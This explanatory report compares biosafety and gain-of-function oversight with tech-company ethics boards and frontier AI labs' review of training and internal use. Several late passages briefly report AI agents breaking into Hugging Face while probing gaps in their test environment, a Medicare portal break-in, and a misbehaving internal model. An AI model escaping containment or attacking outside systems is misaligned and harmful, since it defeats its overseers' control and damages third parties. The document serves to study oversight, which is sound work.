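NIH began to overhaul the whole system in September 2025 (NIH, 2025), and on August 19, 2026 it published a draft policy to replace the Guidelines. The public can comment until October 19. NIH's *Biosafety Modernization Initiative* (2026) schedules the final version for fall 2026, and it would take effect six months after publication. For now, the six levels in the table still apply.

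The most important change is what triggers review. The current Guidelines apply to a technique, making and using recombinant or synthetic genetic material. They exclude a laboratory that grows a lethal but unmodified virus, which other federal rules may cover, but may include one that moves harmless genes between plants. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) instead proposes to cover research that could endanger human health and involves disease-causing microbes, toxins, or genetically modified cells and organisms other than plants.

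The draft also counts *passaging* as genetic modification when it produces a lasting change. Passaging means growing a microbe through a series of animals or cultures so that it adapts to them. It can make a virus more dangerous without anyone splicing a gene, so a rule about splicing can miss it. Screening projects by whether they use recombinant DNA has turned out to have the same weakness as screening them by whether they use AI.

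Some other changes would save reviewers' time. At present the full committee must handle everything that needs approval. Under the new rules, one member or a small group could approve certain classes of low-risk work, such as research with well-characterized cell lines (NIH, 2026). Approval would last up to three years, after which the researcher would have to apply again.

The draft is stricter about accidents. Institutions would have to report to NIH every incident at Levels 3 and 4, including *potential* exposures, and any release that could endanger the community. They would handle minor incidents themselves but post all the reports on a public website. A national center would collect and analyze data on accidents and near misses from many laboratories. This could eventually produce the missing evidence, since a single university has too few serious accidents to learn much from them.

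### When the result is the hazard

A biosafety committee mainly assesses whether a laboratory can contain an organism. Even if containment is perfect, the researchers may release dangerous knowledge when they publish their findings.

In 2011 two teams with NIH funding made H5N1 bird flu spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers often use as stand-ins for people. Ron Fouchier led one team in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the other at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. The virus rarely passed from person to person in nature, but it had killed more than half of people with confirmed infections. Fouchier's team altered a few sites in the virus's genes, then infected one ferret after another with it until it could spread through the air. Kawaoka's team combined a modified surface protein from H5N1 with genes from the much milder 2009 pandemic flu. Ferrets that caught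 either virus through the air generally survived, so the results were less frightening than some headlines suggested. Both teams worked in high-containment laboratories.

The public argument started only when the teams tried to publish. Fouchier described his results at a conference in September 2011, and the teams sent their papers to *Science* and *Nature*. In December, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, recommended that the journals leave out the details someone would need to repeat the experiments. The next month, 39 flu researchers announced a 60-day pause in this kind of work, but the pause lasted a year.

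Supporters of full publication argued that health officials needed to know the mutations to watch for them in wild birds. Critics doubted that many countries tested birds widely or quickly enough for this to help, and thought the papers would be more useful to someone who wanted to start a pandemic. A proposed compromise would have given the full text only to scientists with a good reason to see it, but nobody had a workable way to choose the recipients or stop them from passing it on. In March 2012 the advisory board examined revised versions and supported publishing both papers, Kawaoka's unanimously and Fouchier's by 12 votes to 6. The Dutch government separately made Fouchier apply for an export license before he could send his paper to the journal. Both papers appeared in full that year.

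Whichever side was right, there was little left to decide by then. The viruses were in freezers, a conference audience had heard the main result, editors and reviewers had read the methods, and the board could only make recommendations. It might have made more difference to ask, before NIH funded the work, whether anyone should make an airborne H5N1 at all and whether a safer experiment would answer the same question. In 2004, a National Research Council committee had proposed review before the work starts for seven kinds of experiment, including those that make a pathogen spread more easily, but the government had not made such review compulsory.

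### Fifteen agents and seven effects

The government issued its first policy on dual-use research in March 2012, the same week the advisory board reconsidered the two papers. It told funding agencies to check their projects for work that combined one of 15 listed pathogens and toxins with one of seven effects, such as making a microbe easier to spread or resistant to treatment. A second policy, in 2014, extended oversight to universities. A researcher who used any of the listed pathogens or toxins had to tell a local review body, which decided whether the project was dual-use research of concern and helped write a plan for managing the risk.

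A list of names takes a minute to check, and two people who check it will usually agree. But whoever writes it has to know in advance which organisms matter. In 2012, the list included highly pathogenic bird flu but not the virus behind the SARS outbreak of 2003. The virus that causes COVID-19 wasn't on the list either when it appeared.

Accidents then drew attention back to containment. In 2014 the CDC discovered that dozens of its staff might have been exposed to live anthrax, and that one of its laboratories had sent out a flu sample contaminated with H5N1. That October the US government paused new funding for experiments it expected to make flu, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. The pause lasted until December 2017, when the health department adopted a framework for *enhanced potential pandemic pathogens*.

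The framework described a type of hazard instead of naming organisms. It covered pathogens likely to spread widely among people and make them seriously ill, if researchers had increased either ability. When a funding agency such as NIH expected proposed work to create or use such a pathogen, it had to refer the proposal to a panel in the health department before funding the work.

According to public accounts, the panel had reviewed only three proposals by 2022, when NIH was supporting tens of thousands of projects. Such experiments may be that rare, but a project reached the panel only if somebody at the funding agency recognized it, and the framework excluded some work on surveillance and vaccines. In 2023 the biosecurity advisory board recommended a broader definition and an end to the blanket exclusions, which suggests that it thought too much work was escaping review.

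### Boston, 2022

In October 2022 researchers at Boston University posted a study of a hybrid coronavirus. They had given an early strain of the COVID-19 virus the Omicron variant's spike protein, which the virus uses to enter cells. They wanted to know whether the spike explained why Omicron caused milder disease, and found that it mostly didn't. The hybrid killed eight of ten mice, while Omicron killed none and the early strain killed all of them. The mice were engineered to be highly vulnerable to the virus, so these results are weak evidence of how deadly the hybrid would be in people.

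The university's biosafety committee and the Boston Public Health Commission had approved the experiment. NIH, which had funded some of the team's research, had not considered it. An NIH official said the grant applications hadn't described this experiment and the agency would have wanted to discuss it first. The university answered that it had paid for the work itself and had no duty to tell NIH, although the paper acknowledged NIH grants. It also said the team had made the virus less dangerous, since the hybrid killed fewer mice than the early strain.

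Whether that is correct depends on which parent strain the hybrid is compared with. The hybrid was much deadlier in mice than Omicron. It was slightly less deadly than the early strain, but better at evading the immunity that people already had. A rule that covers "enhanced" pathogens needs to specify which parent to use for comparison, and for a hybrid either choice could be misleading.

The two reviews also had different purposes. The local committee had to decide whether a Level 3 laboratory could contain the hybrid, and it probably could. Under the 2017 framework, the federal panel would have considered whether the knowledge was worth the danger of making the hybrid. Nobody had referred the project to that panel, so discussion of this question began on the day the results came out.

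### From oversight to prohibition

In May 2024 the government combined the dual-use and pandemic-pathogen rules into one policy with a longer list of agents. The policy was due to take effect in May 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens*. On May 5, a day before it did, President Trump signed an executive order that suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, meaning research that makes a biological agent more harmful in certain ways. The order gave officials 120 days to revise or replace the 2024 policy. They took more than a year, during which an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, *Washington must protect Americans from dangerous biological experiments*, criticized the delay.

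The result, the U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), bears the date July 20, 2026, and the White House released it eight days later. It replaces the policies of 2012, 2014, 2017 and 2024. It bans federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research outright. For research that only has the *potential* to become dangerous, it sets up a chain of checks:

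1. The lead researcher decides whether the work would or might fall under the definition, and confirms the answer in writing.
2. If it might, a local body of at least five experts without conflicts of interest helps the researcher to weigh the risks and benefits. For proposals that the agency is considering for funding, they also write a plan to keep the work from crossing the line.
3. An official at the university certifies that the application is accurate.
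4. The funding agency checks the researcher's answer and looks for cases that the university missed.
5. A new federal review body recommends whether the agency should fund the project, if possible within 90 days.

The federal body's title includes the words "independent third-party", but the funding agencies set it up, and government officials sit on it alongside outside experts. It is independent of the laboratory and, at least in principle, of the office that wants to fund the project, but not of the government.

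Much of this doesn't exist yet. The agencies have until October 18 to establish the federal body, and universities have until January to create local ones. NIH is keeping potential gain-of-function projects on hold until it writes its own detailed rules. Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) reports that the policy takes effect in mid-November. It also reports the main scientific objection, that restricting carefully regulated research could leave the country less prepared for the next outbreak. The policy partly allows for this, since reviewers should weigh a project's value for vaccines and treatments against the danger, and officials can request a faster review in an emergency. How much research the policy will stop depends on how the new body interprets the definition.

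The funding gap that mattered in Boston is still partly open. Universities with federal life-science funding must now look for this kind of research, however it is funded, and report it to their main funding agency every year. But the ban covers only federal funding, and the U.S. Government acknowledges that stopping privately funded work would take new legislation. If a university paid for a dangerous experiment itself, the policy would require a report and might put future grants at risk, but it wouldn't clearly forbid the experiment.

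### Lists, honest answers and timing

Cobb (2026), in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, describes the main change as a move from a limited list of pathogens to the potential consequences of the research. The new policy does move away from the pathogen list, but it has its own list of seven effects, nearly the same seven as in 2012.

A definition based on effects would have covered the COVID-19 virus from the start, but it is much harder to apply than a list. Fouchier's team knew it was using H5N1, but it had to run the experiment to find out whether the virus could become airborne in ferrets. The 2026 policy therefore counts an outcome if specialists would give it a "non-trivial likelihood", even if they aren't confident of it. Specialists will disagree about what is trivial. It seems safest to use both methods, with a short list of things that always go to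 review and a question about effects for everything else. Then nobody can argue a listed pathogen out of review, and a new one isn't missed because the list is out of date.

Both methods rely on the researcher to answer honestly and competently. There is no obvious alternative, because the researcher understands the experiment best and a university can't send every grant application to a committee. At the University of Michigan, certain answers on the standard proposal form automatically bring up a self-assessment, which goes to the biosafety staff. This takes little effort, and the researcher doesn't have to decide whether to consult someone, but it doesn't catch a wrong answer on the first form.

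The people who most need checking are therefore the ones who answer no. Under the new policy, the federal body may randomly audit up to 25% of those answers each year, and a researcher who deliberately answers falsely can lose eligibility for federal life-science funding for up to five years. Random audits are a good idea, and they would also show how often honest researchers get the answer wrong. The heavy penalties are more doubtful because they can also apply to someone who fails to recognize and report a dangerous result that nobody expected, which might discourage a nervous researcher from looking too closely at an odd result.

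The policy handles timing better than its predecessors. In the H5N1 and Boston cases, the arguments began after the researchers had finished. Under the policy, local reviewers check approved projects at least once a year. If an experiment unexpectedly starts to look like the banned kind, the researcher must stop at once and notify the university and the funding agency within 24 hours. This rule doesn't depend on anyone having predicted the result.

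### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Biosafety rests on the assumption that a dangerous thing is in a particular place. Someone who stole a virus sample from a freezer would need to keep it alive and know how to grow it. An AI model's trained parameters are a file, and anyone who has the file and suitable computers can run an exact copy, which the developer can't recall. Biology is becoming somewhat more like this, since a skilled laboratory can rebuild some viruses from a published genetic sequence. But that still takes materials and practice, whereas a copied model works as soon as someone loads it.

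A model can also do damage elsewhere while still running on its developer's computers. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were still running on OpenAI's. They found gaps in the test environment by trying one thing after another, which viruses don't do. An inspector who checks that air flows inward in a Level 3 laboratory can be fairly confident that the laboratory will contain future viruses as well as current ones, but a test environment that contained one model may not contain a more capable one.

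AI models have no equivalent of biology's risk groups. Yellow fever virus is in Risk Group 3 because it infected people for centuries and doctors recorded what happened. A new model has no such record before training. Its developer can start from what the previous model could do, much as biologists start from a hybrid's most dangerous parent, and this is probably the best first guess available. But the new model may do things the old one couldn't, and training can have unintended side effects, as in the insecure-code experiment. A classification made before training therefore has to be provisional, and somebody needs to revise it during training.

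The hazard also depends on what the developer connects to the model. The same model can be nearly harmless as a customer-service chatbot and dangerous with a command line and an internet connection. OpenAI's tests after the Hugging Face attack support this. Ebola virus belongs to the same risk group in every laboratory, but a similar label for the model alone would leave out most of this difference.

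Whether biology's rules are binding also depends on who funds the research. NIH has power over universities because they want its grants, but no funder has similar power over the large AI companies. In this respect, the AI companies resemble the biotechnology companies that the Guidelines only encourage to comply. Experience with those biotechnology companies would be a more useful guide than the universities' record, though less of it is public.

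The 2026 American biosecurity policy mostly exempts AI. It doesn't prohibit purely computational research, even if it designs new forms of dangerous microbes, unless it involves a foreign country, institution or person on the government's list of concerns. The policy applies once a researcher proposes to make or modify the microbe. Until the rules change, a laboratory can train a model to design more transmissible viruses, and the federal review body will get involved only when somebody proposes to make one. The White House science office will convene a group to watch developments where biology and AI meet.

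## How have technology companies' ethics committees worked and failed?

Technology companies that pay for their own research have set up their own forms of review, often after a scandal. Some committees review studies of users or paid volunteers, much as an IRB does. Other internal reviews cover products and papers that could harm people outside any study. Some boards are made up of people from outside the company, who usually give advice. People call all of these "ethics boards", but a company with a conscientious committee for user studies can still lack anyone who can question a dangerous test.

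### Studies of users

For a week in January 2012, Facebook changed what 689,003 people saw in their news feeds. It left out some of their friends' cheerful posts for some users, and some of the gloomy ones for others. Adam Kramer of Facebook and two academics found that the mood of the users' own posts changed as well, by about one emotional word in a thousand. When the paper came out in June 2014, most of the anger was about consent. Facebook had not told the users about the experiment, and relied on their acceptance of its general data policy.

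The IRB at Cornell University, where one of the academics worked, concluded that it had nothing to review because Facebook had run the experiment and the Cornell researcher had seen only the results. Facebook didn't need an IRB because it was spending its own money. Both positions were defensible under the Common Rule, and together they meant that no independent committee examined an experiment on more than half a million people.

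In October 2014 Facebook announced a new review process. Studies of a particular group, such as people of a certain age, or of deeply personal matters, such as emotions, would need a closer review before they began. Work with outside academics would get a further review. The review panel consisted of senior researchers and staff from the engineering, legal, privacy and policy teams. Two Facebook employees, Jackman and Kanerva, described the process in a 2016 law review article, *Evolving the IRB*. A manager looked at each proposal first and could send it to a standing group for full review. Among other things, the reviewers considered how the research would benefit society, Facebook's users and Facebook.

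Facebook wrote these triggers in response to the emotion study, so they would naturally have caught it. They are sensible for research on people. But everyone on the panel worked for Facebook, and the company did not publish its detailed guidelines, so outsiders couldn't tell how often the panel refused a study.

Microsoft formed its Research Ethics Review Program earlier, in 2013, to help teams that do academic research with people or people's data. The program gives advice and training as well as reviews. It also supports an IRB, which it registered in 2017 with OHRP, the federal regulator. Registration puts the board on an official list but is weak evidence of how well it works. *Disrupting IRB* (Tsai, 2015) describes how Microsoft built the review system and tailored it to people who do research on the web.

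It is less clear how far the program's reviews extend beyond research participants. *Ethics and Society Review of Artificial Intelligence Research* (2021), by Bernstein, Levi and colleagues at Stanford, praises the program for taking a broader view than most review boards, but Microsoft's own description mentions only the rights and welfare of participants. Reviewers may raise wider questions informally, but a researcher reading the description wouldn't expect them to stop a project because of its effect on people outside the study. The description also doesn't include the number of cases reviewed.

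DeepMind, the London AI laboratory that Google bought in 2014, created a Human Behavioural Research Ethics Committee in about 2019. The company modelled it on IRBs, according to Paterson and Hawkins (2022) in *Best practices for data enrichment*. The committee oversees experiments on people, such as studies of how they make decisions together with an AI system. DeepMind wrote separate rules for the people it pays to label data or rate a model's answers, who are workers rather than research subjects. Under those rules, the company pays them more than the local living wage and tries out each task on a small scale first.

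Company committees of this kind seem to do roughly what an IRB does, and plenty of AI research could use them. McKee (2023), in *Human Participants in AI Research*, used a language model to analyze the papers from two large AI conferences, NeurIPS and AAAI, between 2021 and 2023. About 9% of the papers collected new data from people, and only 25.8% of those reported an independent ethics review (53.6% at NeurIPS and 9.9% at AAAI). These numbers don't measure how companies behave, because many of the researchers worked at universities and some probably had a review but didn't report it. But the numbers do suggest that many AI researchers don't think a paper has to report ethics review.

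### Sensitive research at DeepMind

DeepMind also had an Institutional Review Committee, which McKee dates to 2019. Its remit was much wider than an IRB's, despite the similar name. Kavukcuoglu, Kohli and colleagues (2022), in *How our principles helped define AlphaFold's release*, write that it met every two weeks to evaluate the company's projects, papers and collaborations, whether or not they involved human subjects. Its members rotated and included machine learning researchers, ethicists, engineers, and experts in safety, security and policy.

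One example is AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shape of a protein. Before releasing it, DeepMind consulted more than 30 outside experts in fields such as biology, biosecurity and human rights. The experts thought AlphaFold would not make it meaningfully easier to do harm with proteins, because so many practical obstacles remained. DeepMind had considered leaving out low-confidence predictions, but the experts persuaded the company to keep them and label them clearly. DeepMind's committee then endorsed the release of the papers, the code and a free public database, which now covers more than 200 million proteins.

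This review was serious work on a question that an IRB would never have asked. But DeepMind chose the example, which is flattering because the reviewers agreed to publish a major scientific advance. Kavukcuoglu and colleagues say that reviewers regularly suggested research to "change or slow", which is weaker than a power to forbid it, but not how often researchers followed the suggestions. The review they describe in detail was also mostly about how to release a finished system. By 2023 the company, now called Google DeepMind, had a Responsibility and Safety Council that recommended whether to continue developing or deploying a model.

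### Sensitive products at Microsoft

Microsoft staff must notify the company's Office of Responsible AI of any *sensitive use* of AI. Microsoft's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* defines this as a use that could significantly affect individuals or society, for instance people's physical safety, human rights or opportunities in life. A specialist team then advises on the project. Separately, the company reviews generative AI products and features before release.

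Microsoft conducted more than 450 sensitive-use reviews between July 2025 and June 2026, according to its *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026). Over 30% of them concerned agentic AI, and about 30% came from staff who build custom systems for customers. In the same period the company reviewed nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features. That is about nine sensitive-use reviews and 48 product reviews a week, so at least the product reviews must be largely routine. Giving most products a standard check and a smaller number a closer review is a reasonable way to use reviewers' time.

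These numbers show that the process is busy, but not that it prevents harm, because they don't include how many projects the reviewers stopped or changed. Biometric Update's *Microsoft outlines approach to regulating risks of its biometric tech* reports the company's claim that it has declined to build and deploy some AI applications. In one public case, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said in 2019 that the company had refused to sell face recognition to a California police force that wanted to scan people's faces whenever officers stopped them. Microsoft thought the system would wrongly flag too many women and people of color. Turning down a sale costs a company revenue, so it is better evidence of preventing harm than the number of completed reviews.

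The trigger depends on how someone will use a system. This works well for the California sale, where the customer and purpose were known, but less well for a training run, when developers may not have decided what the model is for. The pre-release reviews come too late to fill this gap. Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025) says the company reviewed every flagship model it added to its Azure OpenAI Service, but another company had already trained and tested those models.

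Meta, Facebook's parent company, has tried to save even more of its reviewers' time. NPR reported in May 2025 that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of its assessments of risks to privacy and society. Product teams would fill in a questionnaire and usually get an instant decision. Meta said it would automate only low-risk decisions and keep human experts for new and complicated problems, but internal documents suggested it was also considering automation in sensitive areas such as AI safety. Like the biosafety forms, the questionnaire depends on honest answers from the people who want to go ahead.

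### A test in India

In 2022 Microsoft and OpenAI had a joint Deployment Safety Board, which was supposed to approve major releases of OpenAI's technology. In June 2024 Kevin Roose of The New York Times reported a claim by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India without the board's approval. Kokotajlo had heard about the test from others. He also said that the board learned of it after reports that Bing was behaving strangely, and did nothing to prevent a wider release.

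Microsoft at first denied that the test had used GPT-4. After the article appeared, the company confirmed that the test had used the model and that the board had not approved it beforehand. In *The Optimist* (2025), a biography of OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, the journalist Keach Hagey writes that one of OpenAI's directors learned of the breach from an employee rather than from management.

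There is no sign that the test seriously hurt anyone. But unlike most of the bodies described here, this board was supposed to approve releases in advance, and it couldn't do so when the product team didn't ask. A university researcher who skips the IRB risks losing federal money, and a journal may refuse the paper, but nobody at Microsoft is known to have been penalized for skipping the safety board. The board also needed a way to find out what the companies were running, such as a technical block on releasing a model without a recorded approval.

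### Google's "sensitive topics"

Google's review of research papers shows that a company can use a powerful review process for the wrong purpose. Large companies normally check papers for trade secrets and personal data before publication. In 2020 Google added another review for "sensitive topics". That December, Reuters reported, citing internal documents, that researchers had to consult the legal, policy and public relations teams before working on subjects such as face analysis, or the classification of people by race, gender or politics. The listed topics also included China, the oil industry, and systems that recommend content, which are central to Google's YouTube.

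Reuters reported that, in at least three cases, Google asked researchers not to portray its technology negatively. A senior manager told the team behind a paper on recommendation systems to "take great care to strike a positive tone". The final version left out references to Google's products.

That same month Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's ethical AI team, left the company after a dispute over another paper. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021) criticized large language models for their energy use, for the biases they learn from the internet, and for producing fluent text that misleads people. Google told her to withdraw the paper or remove the names of Google employees. Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, said the paper ignored relevant work and had come in too late for proper review. Gebru said Google fired her, while the company said it had accepted her resignation.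 Kirkham (2022), in *Industrial Limitations on Academic Freedom in Computer Science*, argues that Google took over a decision that belonged to the conference's reviewers. The conference accepted the paper, which became one of the best-known criticisms of large language models.

A company can have good reasons to delay or change a paper, even if its researchers object. The chemists who got their software to propose nerve agents withheld the details, and a reviewer would have been right to require this. But a reviewer can use the same power to remove a criticism of YouTube, and can call either subject sensitive. The important difference is whom the change protects. If reviewers must write down what harm they expect and to whom, someone can later check their judgment. It also helps to exclude the public relations team from the review, since its job is to protect the company.

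Kirkham wants research with industry ties to be reviewed by a body independent of both companies and universities, ideally one that works like a tribunal. It would mainly consider effects on society, including whether a company had steered the research to its own advantage. He proposed this in an opinion paper, and nobody has tested it. A tribunal would also struggle to review unpublished work quickly. But he is right that adding an ordinary IRB to a company wouldn't solve this problem, because the people Google's edits could harm were mostly its users and the public.

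After a former employee, Frances Haugen, leaked internal research in 2021 on how Instagram affected teenagers, The Wall Street Journal reported that Facebook had slowed down some products while staff carried out "reputational reviews". These covered possible harm to children and criticism of Facebook. The two often overlap, but a review mainly about reputation will give less attention to harm that nobody is likely to discover.

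### Outside boards

DeepMind tried early on to bring outsiders into its ethics review. Google reportedly agreed to create an ethics committee when it bought the company. TechCentral.ie's *Google's DeepMind launches ethics unit* repeats a Guardian report that DeepMind consistently refused to say who was on the committee, what it discussed, or whether it had met. Without that information, people outside the company could not rely on the committee, however good its work may have been.

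DeepMind's health division, which made software for British hospitals, was far more open. It set up a panel of nine independent reviewers in 2016. According to the DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2018), members didn't have to sign non-disclosure agreements and could commission outside analysis at DeepMind's expense. The company's one condition was that they publish a report every year. DeepMind picked the members itself and said it wanted people who could be "angry and critical" (DeepMind, 2017).

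The panel's members were willing to criticize DeepMind Health, and their 2018 report warned that it might gain excessive monopoly power. That November, Google announced that it would absorb the division, and the panel ended. DeepMind said the arrangement had suited a British operation but would not suit a global one. There is no evidence that the company closed the panel because of its criticism. But the panel's main power was to publish, and nothing in the arrangement ensured that it would survive a reorganization.

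Google's next outside board lasted nine days. On March 26, 2019, the company announced an Advanced Technology External Advisory Council of eight people, who were to meet four times that year to discuss subjects such as face recognition. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition against one member, Kay Coles James, because of her views on transgender people and immigrants. James was the president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative research institute. Critics also objected to Dyan Gibbens, who ran a drone company. Another member, the privacy researcher Alessandro Acquisti, withdrew. Google closed the council on April 4, before it had met.

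Google's council reviewed nothing, so its failure doesn't show whether outside advice is useful. Google had picked people with different political views, which is defensible if a board is supposed to reflect the public. But it hadn't explained how it chose them, and it hadn't persuaded its own researchers to accept the choice. It also gave the council no power to decide anything, which left the members with so little to do that the argument was bound to be about who they were.

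Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, had a more successful ethics board for several years. The company set it up in 2018 with outside experts on policing, technology and civil liberties. In 2019 the board advised against putting face recognition on body cameras, partly because the technology made more mistakes with women and people of color. Axon agreed not to sell the feature, which is one of the clearest cases of an outside board changing what a technology company did.

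The board then spent more than a year considering a drone armed with a Taser. In the spring of 2022 it voted 8 to 4 against even a limited trial with the police. On May 24 a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. Nine days later Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, announced that the company would develop Taser drones for schools, with cameras that could give the police live video. Within days nine board members resigned and Axon paused the project.

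Twelve board members had voted on the trial, though some accounts give the board 11 members. Axon had consulted the board about the drone over many months, though some accounts say it hadn't. It had not consulted the board about putting drones in schools or about the cameras. Smith believed the idea could save children's lives and needed public discussion right away. His critics thought that after a massacre was exactly when the company needed someone to slow it down. The board had no veto, so its members' strongest option was to resign, which they could do only once. Resigning worked in the sense that the project stopped.

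Axon later set up a different advisory council. In December 2025 the Associated Press reported that police in Edmonton, Canada, were testing Axon body cameras with face recognition. The technology had improved since 2019, and Axon described the test as early research. Barry Friedman, who had chaired the old board, criticized the company for going ahead without enough public debate or independent evaluation. The board's biggest success had lasted about six years and depended on Axon continuing to agree.

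A company can bind itself more firmly, as Meta has done with its Oversight Board. The board makes binding decisions on whether particular posts stay on Facebook and Instagram, and Meta funds it through a separate trust. But it rules on individual pieces of content and has no say over what Meta's researchers train or test. Companies have been more willing to give up control over a single post than over a product or an experiment.

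### What ethics staff say

Famous cases are a biased sample, since a committee that quietly prevents something rarely makes the news. Interviews with people who work on responsible AI give a better idea of ordinary practice. Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2021) interviewed 26 practitioners from 19 organizations for *Where Responsible AI Meets Reality*. Many said their companies acted in response to bad publicity or pressure from customers. Their performance targets often rewarded other work.

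Ali, Christin and colleagues interviewed 25 people for *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023) and found much the same. Ethics staff had trouble getting attention in companies organized around product launches, and couldn't easily express their results in the numbers managers wanted. Frequent reorganizations broke up the relationships they relied on. As a result, people who raised a problem took a personal risk. In March 2023, for example, Microsoft laid off the last members of a team that helped product designers apply its AI principles. The company kept its Office of Responsible AI, which runs the sensitive-use reviews.

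Engineers who aren't on an ethics team have even less support. Widder, Zhen and colleagues surveyed 115 people who worked on software and interviewed 21 of them for *It's About Power* (2023). Some had refused work or resigned over what their systems would be used for. Others felt they couldn't, for example because they needed the money or their visa depended on the job. A company that relies on its staff to speak up will hear less from those who can't risk losing their jobs.

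The studies used small samples of volunteers, and people with a grievance may be more willing to talk, so the results can't show how many companies have these problems. But the interviewees worked at many different companies and described similar obstacles, so the problems are unlikely to be confined to a few bad employers.

*Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17. It reports that industry and non-profit organizations lack formal ethics review, which makes it harder to do research on people there. This finding rests on three interviewees, only one of whom worked in industry. It can't be true of every company, since Microsoft and DeepMind both created ethics review committees, but it is more plausible for smaller organizations. One interviewee, a manager at a non-profit, got around the problem by paying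 for fellowships for university students, whose institutions could provide ethical oversight. This is practical for a survey or an interview study, but it wouldn't help with a training run that has no human subjects.

### The cases compared

| Body | Was it consulted? | Could it block the work? | Who chose its members? | What ended or changed it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cornell's IRB, on Facebook's emotion study | Yes, but it decided that it had nothing to review | Not Facebook's part of the work | Cornell | Facebook created its own review after the outcry in 2014 |
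| Microsoft Research's ethics program and IRB | Routinely, on academic research with people | Yes, for studies under the Common Rule; otherwise unclear | Microsoft | Still running; Microsoft registered the IRB in 2017 |
| DeepMind's Institutional Review Committee | Yes, on AlphaFold's release | Unclear; it suggested changes and endorsed releases | DeepMind | Google DeepMind had a Responsibility and Safety Council by 2023 |
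| Microsoft's sensitive-use review | More than 450 times in the year to June 2026 | Microsoft says it has declined some projects | Microsoft | Still running |
| Microsoft and OpenAI's joint safety board | Not before the India test | In principle | The two companies | No public change after the breach |
| Google's "sensitive topics" review | Yes, on research and papers | Managers could demand changes or withdrawal | Google, from its legal, policy and public relations staff | Google promised a smoother process in 2021 |
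| DeepMind Health's review panel | Yes, with broad access | No, but it could publish criticism | DeepMind | Google absorbed the division in 2018 |
| Google's external advisory council | Never met | No | Google | Google closed it after nine days |
| Axon's ethics board | On a police trial of the drone, but not on the plan for schools | No | Axon | Nine members resigned in 2022, and Axon later set up another council |

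## How do frontier AI companies review training and internal use?

Companies that build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems, used to focus their safety reviews on the period just before release. After the incidents of 2026, they paid more attention to training, testing and internal use. OpenAI has published the most about how it reviews them, probably because it had the most to explain. Nearly everything known about each company's procedure comes from the company itself.

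### Who decides at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its main safety policy since 2023, requires stricter safeguards for models that reach certain levels of ability in fields such as biology and hacking. OpenAI won't deploy a model that reaches the *High* level until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. A model that reaches the *Critical* level also needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it.

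The Safety Advisory Group (SAG), made up of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company, runs the framework and recommends which safeguards a model needs. The company's leadership can approve or reject these recommendations, so SAG is weaker than an IRB. Under the 2025 version of the framework, the chief executive or someone he designates makes the final decision.

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) oversees the leadership's decisions. The committee is part of the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. When OpenAI changed its corporate structure in October 2025, Delaware's attorney general announced that the committee could require extra safeguards or halt a release, even one that met the company's own thresholds. It is less clear whether the committee could halt a training run.

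OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote in 2026 to meet its legal duties in California and the European Union, adds a document to this process. Before OpenAI accepts a model's risk, it writes down why the risk is acceptable and what could later make that judgment wrong. The document draws on recommendations from SAG and any outside experts OpenAI has consulted. If the remaining risk is low enough, the company may approve the model for further development and internal use as well as for release. Stating in advance what would undermine the decision is good practice because it lets people check later whether any of those things have happened.

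However, this procedure applies to models that OpenAI has released, and only "in some cases" to internal use, where a model might get around human oversight. It is also aimed at enormous harms, such as a single incident that kills more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. The break-in at Australia's Medicare portal did far less harm. OpenAI's "loss of control" category does include a model acting on its own in ways that would be theft or extortion if a person did them, but OpenAI calls most of the risk levels for this category exploratory.

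OpenAI decides whether a model has crossed a threshold largely by testing it before deployment. A review that waits for the results comes too late to prevent harm that starts during testing, as the attack on Hugging Face did.

### The August pause

Immediately after that attack, OpenAI paused frontier models in its research clusters wherever a run could execute code or use tools with access to the internet, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Staff then reviewed each workload to decide which could safely resume.

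On August 7, OpenAI announced a second problem in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It could not rule out that Astra, a model it had not yet released, had reached the Critical level for hacking. OpenAI treats a model as having crossed a threshold if it can't rule this out. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the company had committed to pausing development at the Critical level to work out further safeguards.

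On August 18 OpenAI announced what it had stopped:

- It had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment.
- Its largest planned frontier reinforcement learning run was still on hold while staff did smaller runs to check the model's behavior and the safeguards. (OpenAI restarted this run on August 28, according to its later post *Path to Astra*.)
- A significant number of Astra workloads were waiting to move to more secure systems. Safety research had priority in the move.

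Work that already met the new standards continued, including some training and testing of Astra. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were both taking precautions, such as slowing some releases, but that neither was stopping.

OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", but it wrote in a post that day that the Hugging Face attack and the Astra finding had made the work more urgent. Fortune called the pause the first time OpenAI had halted aspects of AI development over safety. That is correct only if internal use doesn't count as development, because OpenAI had announced on July 20 that it had suspended employees' access to a long-running model that misbehaved.

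The announcement doesn't name the person or committee that ordered the pause, and it doesn't mention SAG. OpenAI had had a written procedure for this situation for years. Outsiders can see that the company slowed down when it reached the relevant threshold, which is encouraging, but they can't tell whether the decision came through that procedure or from a few executives.

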